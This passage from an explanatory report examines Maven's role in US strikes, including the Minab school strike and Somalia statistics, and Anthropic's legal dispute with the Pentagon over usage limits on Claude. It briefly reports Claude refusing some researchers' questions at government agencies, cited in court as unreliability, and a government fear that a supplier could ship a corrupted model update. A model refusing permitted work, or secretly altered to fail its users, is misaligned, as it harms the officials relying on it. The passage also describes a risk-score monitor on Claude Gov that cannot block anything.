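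The officials and contractors behind Maven like to express its speed in staff. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg in North Carolina had outperformed the targeting cell of about 2,000 people behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In his October interview, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With a 40-hour week, his figures imply:

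- Before: 50 people × 80 hours ÷ 1,000 strikes = 4 hours of work per strike
- Now: 4 hours ÷ 1,000 strikes = 14.4 seconds per strike

This is less than the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. said he spent on each name from Lavender, though the two numbers may measure different work. B. was describing his check of a target, while Sankar was describing planning, which could mean matching aircraft and bombs to targets others had already verified. Sankar also works for the company that sells the system. Even so, his comparison leaves the planner no time to check anything, so any checking has to happen before or after those four hours.

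The Pentagon committed to Maven long-term during the war. In a letter of 9 March, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, told military leaders that Maven would become a program of record, which gives a project a settled place in the budget. He expected the change to take effect by the end of September, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) notes that every regional command was already using Maven by then. In September, Stanley described newer uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

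### The argument that speed makes strikes more precise

Stanley argues that people and machines both make mistakes, but make fewer when they work together. He says the software processes data quickly and a person then adds context, military judgement and legal intent, "to drastically reduce the errors". Karp said that the United States can now fight "with great precision". The software could save analysts from copying coordinates, giving them time to compare a building with last week's images. It could also stop an officer from overlooking a protected site by displaying all such sites on the same map. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some in the field hope for this, while others insist that technology is no substitute for professional judgement.

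The argument depends on whether commanders use the time they save to scrutinise each target more closely or to attack more targets. The staffing comparisons that officials and Palantir publicise are all about attacking more targets. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that commanders may also become too willing to defer to the software's recommendations, according to Futurism.

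It also depends on how well the algorithms recognise objects, and the published results are old or undated. According to Manson's book, the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Airwars also gives a figure below 30% for deserts such as western Iraq's, where the weather can abruptly change how the landscape looks. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing an overall accuracy of roughly 60%. Developers have had time to improve the models since the earliest tests, and Stanley says his office tests its algorithms diligently, but no test result for the version used in Iran appears to be public.

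As with Lavender's 90%, a newer accuracy figure for Maven would mean little unless the Pentagon said what it was a percentage of. Even if Maven recognised every truck correctly, that would not establish whether the driver was a fighter.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. Shabibi takes this account from Manson's book, which first made Maven's role public.

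A man named Barakat, who was in the vehicle, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, tore off his right arm and damaged his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

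On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If the men were farm workers, the error was the commander's judgment, made during a raid, that the vehicle was a threat. The software still contributed to the outcome, since nobody would have attacked the vehicle if it had gone unseen. Better detection can therefore lead to more civilian deaths when the people who receive the detections are no better able to tell who is inside.

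### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes, using Airwars' records of Somalia for the two years on either side of December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes the investigation. Deaths per strike are the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

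| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase comes from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 deaths. That rate is based on few incidents. Eight more deaths in the first period, which a single bomb could cause, would have made the two rates equal.

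The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. His administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without new software. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed rules, and reported that civilian casualty counts also rose in other US war zones.

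The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the way researchers found and counted deaths may have changed during the second period. The official count can't be used to check these records. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, while Airwars' minimum for the four years in the table is 104 deaths.

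Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The data support this, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, because deaths might have risen further without the software. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but that assurance is not evidence of Maven's effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used AI with strikes under the same rules that did not, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

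### "No way of knowing"

In one case, even the military said it could not tell whether AI had helped to identify the target. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

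When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because an investigation that could not establish whether staff used AI is weak evidence that they did not.

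The military's procedures make such an answer likely. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they address whether a strike hurt civilians, not what technology selected the target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, considers this inadequate. She argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike, and that commanders should be able to examine the intelligence behind the strike.

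Record-keeping of this kind is possible. Whitworth has said the NGA uses AI so routinely that it created a standard label for AI-assisted intelligence products. The label would help an investigator only if staff copied it into the file on each strike, along with the names of the model and the person who approved the target.

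## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, calls the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century. Insiders have described how the target passed through Maven, which they have not done for most strikes of the war.

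These insiders are unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They told Bloomberg they could share only part of what they knew. The full inquiry began in March, and they said that by September it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Commercial satellite images support what the officials said about the history of the site, and a New York Times report from March supports what they said about outdated intelligence. They are the only source for the claim that staff relied too much on AI.

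Counts of the dead differ slightly. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the anti-war site Antiwar.com. The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The news agency EFE also gives 156, but it counts nine parents and leaves out the driver and the unborn child. Airwars spent months verifying names and identified 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. Iran's mission to the UN uses 168 in Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. Press reports often call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but by the prosecutor's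 count 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls.

### An old entry in the database

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. It had operated since 2016, and satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Until the strike, 403 children attended.

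At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a system not connected to the military's main intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. The main database continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. The published accounts mention only "changes" and "modifications", so the analyst may have seen new walls without recognising a school. New walls alone were a reason to re-examine the site, but nobody with access to the main entry seems to have done so in the seven years before the strike.

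The New York Times had reported in March that Central Command created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relays this account, which came from people briefed on the preliminary inquiry. Both accounts therefore trace the error to a record that was wrong years before the war.

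### From the database to the first day's list

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the naval division of the IRGC was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site, which was still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven along with other potential targets. It emerged as one of the targets recommended for the first day.

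In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. The New Indian Express, in an explainer based partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

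People reviewed the target after Maven recommended it. By doctrine, this work involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and "targeteers", who plan how to attack. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high at each stage.

Several reviewers can miss the same mistake if each of them takes the classification as given. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the IRGC will ask whether the law allows an attack on an IRGC building, and the answer is usually yes. A weapons planner will ask which missile can destroy a building of that size. Neither has to ask whether the IRGC still uses it. Suppose that five reviewers each have an even chance of spotting an error, and that each checks the site independently. All five will then miss it only about 3% of the time:

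0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

If all five reviewers rely on the same database entry, however, they will all miss the error when that entry is wrong. Adding a sixth reviewer who reads the same entry does not help, but checking a recent photograph would.

### What "overreliance" meant

The officials said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a proposed target. This is different from the software picking the school and officers obeying, which the phrase "overreliance on AI" could suggest. It is not clear why the staff expected Maven to flag such problems.

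Automation bias usually means relying too much on what a machine recommends. In the Minab strike, staff apparently also assumed that the machine had done some of the checking for them. This is like a driver assuming her tyres are fine because no warning light is on, when her car has no tyre sensor.

Palantir denied that it had to answer for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software had failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

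After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions have already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

The new functions partly support Palantir's defence. If the company had to build them after the strike, Maven probably could not do on 28 February what the staff expected of it. But the functions also show that such a check was technically possible, or became possible within months. The Pentagon could have ordered one before the war, and Palantir could have proposed one.

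Palantir also did not say in its reply whether anyone had told the staff what Maven did not check. Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, keep the software running from inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. They were well placed to hear about any misunderstanding, though there is no evidence that they did. The contract may settle whether Palantir or the Pentagon was responsible for the data, but it could not protect the school unless someone at the Pentagon checked the entry.

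### Would planners have chosen the school without AI?

Planners working without Maven would probably have made the same mistake if they had used the same database. The entry was wrong before anyone fed it into Maven, and they would have read the same classification. They would also have had the same instruction to cripple the IRGC's navy, whose complex adjoined the school. An important difference from Lavender is that the software at Minab passed on a suspicion that came from people, while Lavender itself produced the suspicion that a man was a fighter. The New Indian Express finds no evidence in the published reports that an AI system chose the school independently.

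Planners without Maven might still have removed the school from the list later. Preparing targets by hand takes longer and involves more people, any of whom might have opened a recent satellite image and noticed a football pitch. They would also have had no reason to think that software was checking for outdated entries.

More time would have helped only if staff had used it to look at new evidence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, lists outdated imagery among the causes investigators found. An imagery specialist studying a photograph from before 2016 for an afternoon will still see part of a military base. People working by hand can also trust an intelligence agency's entry too much.

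The pace of the attack is harder to separate from the software. The administration chose that pace, but Maven made it easier to demand. Without Maven, Central Command might have had to find more planners, start later or attack fewer sites on the first day. A later start would have given the school the best chance of being spared, if someone had used the time to check it. A shorter target list might not have saved it, because planners would have dropped the least important targets first and the IRGC's navy was a priority.

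AI therefore probably did not put the school on the target list, but it may well have made people less likely to remove it. The Pentagon could test this by publishing the date of the latest image each reviewer opened and how long each spent on the file.

### A civilian-harm team of one

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams mapped where civilians lived, worked or studied near possible targets, assessed whether any were likely to be present and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021.

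Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten members to one.

No one on the civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The rules did not require a review, but reviews had become routine in recent years.

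A rough calculation illustrates the effect of the cuts. If a first look at each target takes half an hour, which is an invented figure, a thousand targets take 500 hours. Working ten hours a day, a team of ten would need five days and one person would need 50. At that rate, the single remaining member could not have covered the list in the days before the war, but could have started with sites in towns and next to homes if commanders had asked. Even ten people would have made no difference if commanders had left them out of the planning.

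According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. But the civilian-harm staff would have had a better chance than most reviewers of finding the mistake. A lawyer or weapons planner could do their work without questioning the site's classification, whereas anyone mapping the civilians around the target would have had to look at the neighbourhood, where a school with several hundred pupils was operating openly.

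### The UN mission's finding on war crimes

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The UN Human Rights Council had set up the mission in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. In the same report, the mission accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

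The mission first had to establish who fired the missiles. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* explains that only the United States, among the countries fighting in the war, has Tomahawks. The mission then considered whether a missile had missed the neighbouring base. It concluded from the repeated hits that the school was the "intended point of impact".

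Truthout, a progressive American news site, takes this to mean that the United States intended to strike a civilian target. The words it quotes support only the conclusion that the strike hit the building it was aimed at, since an officer can deliberately hit a building while believing that it is a barracks.

The mission next considered the duty to verify a target and found that the United States had neither updated its databases nor confirmed what the building was. Murals, school signs and a playground identified it as a school, and information about them was publicly available before the strike, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described much the same failure. Amnesty International had concluded in March that US forces broke the law by not taking all feasible precautions. That month, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks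 on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) said that the United States appeared not to have taken them and should investigate the attack as a war crime.

The mission said that the failure to verify went beyond negligence. It accused the United States of attacking "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and of acting recklessly. Its evidence included actions and statements in which Trump and Hegseth had dismissed practices meant to protect civilians.

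The argument is weakest here, because the two men's statements show their attitude to the rules but not what anyone knew about this building. If reviewers were highly confident that it belonged to the IRGC, as the officials reportedly said, they were not aware of a substantial risk that it was a school, and negligence would describe their conduct better than recklessness.

The case that someone acted recklessly is stronger against the people who decided how the work would be done. Even if 99% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are correct, ten are wrong. A commander who shortens the checks and leaves out the civilian-harm staff can expect some mistakes to get through, without knowing which ones. A court would have to decide whether knowing this in general amounts to being aware of a risk to one particular building.

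The mission is not a court and its findings do not bind the United States, but national courts and international tribunals can use them in criminal investigations. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. For the whole report, it interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. It could not examine the American side from within because the US government did not answer its three letters, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

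The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither reply addressed whether anyone had verified the target.

### Who has answered for the strike so far

By late November 2026, one senior officer had partly explained the strike in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also promised transparency. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the attack that the United States was responsible.

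President Trump's statements have varied. In March he suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, arguing that "other nations have Tomahawks". In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. More than 70 congressional Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October with questions about civilian casualties in Iran. A week later, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. An official said only that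 the investigation was ongoing and that there were "no updates to announce at this time".

A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the inquiry complete, and the provision would not by itself make the report public. The Senate's draft would require the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations. In October, negotiators were still working on a joint text.

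So far the UN mission has judged the conduct of the United States as a state, and there is no public record of a court or military tribunal judging any individual. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution asking Congress to impeach Hegseth. In it, Massie accuses him of ignoring laws meant to protect civilians and links the strike to his dismantling of the civilian-harm teams and his removal of senior military lawyers.

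On 24 November, a court in Tehran held the first hearing in the families' civil suit for compensation from the United States. An Iranian vice-president said his government had also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an Iranian report. The United States does not belong to that court, and an Iranian judge has no obvious way to make Washington pay.

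There is no public record of anyone at the Pentagon or Palantir losing their post or facing charges over the strike, or of the United States compensating any family. Nine months after the strike, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the children's deaths. By contrast, after the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the US military accepted that it had killed a civilian and wrote to his relatives.

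## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to limit how the US military could use the model through the terms on which it supplied it. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, but the military kept using Claude inside Maven during the war. Two courts have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.

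### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

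In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March.

In January 2026, US forces bombed Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Claude's role remains unclear. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin's order does not name the operation. According to Scientific American, Anthropic disputed that its outreach signalled disapproval of any specific operation.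 The government did not contest in court that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic had no objection.

Meanwhile, Hegseth, the defense secretary, had extended the demand in a memorandum of 9 January, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also complained of models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a person familiar with his thinking who said the remark was aimed at Anthropic.

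On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei replied publicly that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

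### The two exceptions

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) names "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons" as the exceptions the company requested. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic gave different reasons for each exception.

Anthropic argues that surveillance law is out of date. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population. Surveillance of this kind can therefore be lawful simply because no legislator foresaw it.

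Anthropic's argument on weapons mainly concerns reliability. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but says the Pentagon did not accept.

The weapons exception resembles a crane manufacturer's load limit, which states what the crane can lift and does not usurp anyone's authority. The surveillance exception is a judgement about what American law ought to forbid, so the Pentagon has a much stronger case for objecting to a company making it.

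### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the point more calmly in a post that MeriTalk quotes, writing that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law that binds him, but neither can easily remove the head of a private company who disapproves of a lawful operation.

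Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. A practical objection is that officers cannot plan around a supplier that might not answer the phone. Anthropic described the arrangement as flexibility, and Lin's order found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

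The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the immediate stakes were small, and the dispute was over who could later decide to use Claude for those purposes.

### What a usage policy can enforce

Lin's order calls Anthropic's policy "a purely contractual limit", which is weaker than the word "veto" suggests. Claude reaches military users through other companies' systems, including Palantir's Maven, and those companies agree to the policy. After delivering the model, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

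If an intelligence unit broke the rule on surveillance, Anthropic would have to learn of it from the contractor, a leak or a newspaper. Anthropic could then complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the copy already inside the classified network would keep working.

Training reaches further, because a model can be trained to refuse certain requests and will keep that behaviour on the classified network. But the model has only the text and data it receives. If an officer asks it to rank a thousand sites by importance, it has no reliable way to determine whether a lawyer will examine the ranking or a drone will act on it.

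The restriction on weapons is also narrow, since Amodei defined it as covering only those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". It does not cover a system that proposes targets to an officer, even if the officer approves each one in 20 seconds. Anthropic listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses it supported. At Minab several people reviewed the target, so full compliance with Anthropic's terms would not have protected the school.

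### What other laboratories accepted

By 24 February, Anthropic was the only one of its peers still not supplying the military's new internal network, according to AP's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company’s AI* (2026). The Pentagon had added Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, in January. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If the department followed its own memorandum, the other companies had accepted "any lawful use".

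OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal message that soon leaked. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the message's tone and added that OpenAI had later called the announcement confusing. He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. A technical filter could in principle stop some requests that a contract clause cannot, but how much it protects depends on who controls it and whether the customer can switch it off.

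Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their companies' leaders and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The designation, and six more months of use

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March. They were based on a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic and had completed the memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement.

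Because of the phase-out, the Pentagon fought the opening months of the war with a model it had officially classed as a risk. Anthropic offered to keep supplying it, at nominal cost, so that troops would not lose their tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Continued use does not by itself refute the Pentagon's fears, since software is hard to replace quickly during a war. Those fears are harder to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security. He wrote of a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

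The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted new version. Any AI supplier could technically do this, and tests before deployment could miss a hidden fault. The government conceded, however, that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar models, which left its distrust of the company as the remaining objection.

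### Two rulings on one company

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

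| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent required | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Procedural failings | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation stands |

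The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The court held that the second law requires only a reasonable concern that the product might fail the military. As evidence of such a concern, it accepted Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin had given little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

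The courts disagreed about why the government imposed the ban. Lin concluded that it wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out, in breach of the First Amendment. She relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" and on Michael's memo, which says the risk grew as Anthropic became hostile "through the press". The appeals court found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term had prompted the designation. The ultimatum supports that finding, because Hegseth threatened to act if Anthropic refused the term two days before Amodei's public statement. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and the government could have ended the contract if it only wanted a different supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

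The appeals court's majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reading could reach far beyond Anthropic, since every AI developer trains its models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

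Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

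Anthropic entered December with one win and one loss, and the loss matters more for military work. Under the surviving designation, the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, while Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's other business, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The department had set a 30 September deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic, and according to Palantir, Claude had been replaced by October.

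### Neither a contract nor a promise

One can reject both sides' claims to set the limits. A usage policy is a private document that the company can change in negotiation, as Anthropic did when it dropped most of its restrictions. Nobody outside the company can compel it to keep the rest. Anthropic also cannot question or penalize an officer over how he used Claude. The Pentagon's assurance is similarly weak because the department decides for itself what is lawful, mostly in secret, and can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

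The courts have ruled on whether the government may punish a supplier, but they have not decided whether anyone used Claude lawfully in Caracas or Iran. Even Lin, who condemned the ban, said the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. A department that dislikes a supplier's restriction can therefore buy from a company that does not impose it.

Congress could write the two exceptions into a law that would bind every supplier and administration until Congress changed it. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI supports doing so. Legislators would also need to know how the military uses these models, but they learned little even about the ban. Existing law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. According to Lin's order, he sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. A Senate bill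 would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents.

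## Autonomous weapons and the treaty talks in Geneva

Anthropic tried to keep Claude out of weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 parties had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. They agreed instead to work on a text until 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding.

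### Drones that lose contact with the pilot

In Ukraine, a pilot usually steers a small attack drone by live video over a radio link. The picture often fails close to the target, because a jammer blocks the signal or the drone drops behind trees or a hill. Ukrainian manufacturers therefore fit some drones with a small computer that follows an object in the camera image. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link is lost.

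In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the American think tank CSIS, Bondar (2025) estimated that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army then needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten, so it has a strong reason to buy the software even if it does not want to replace its pilots.

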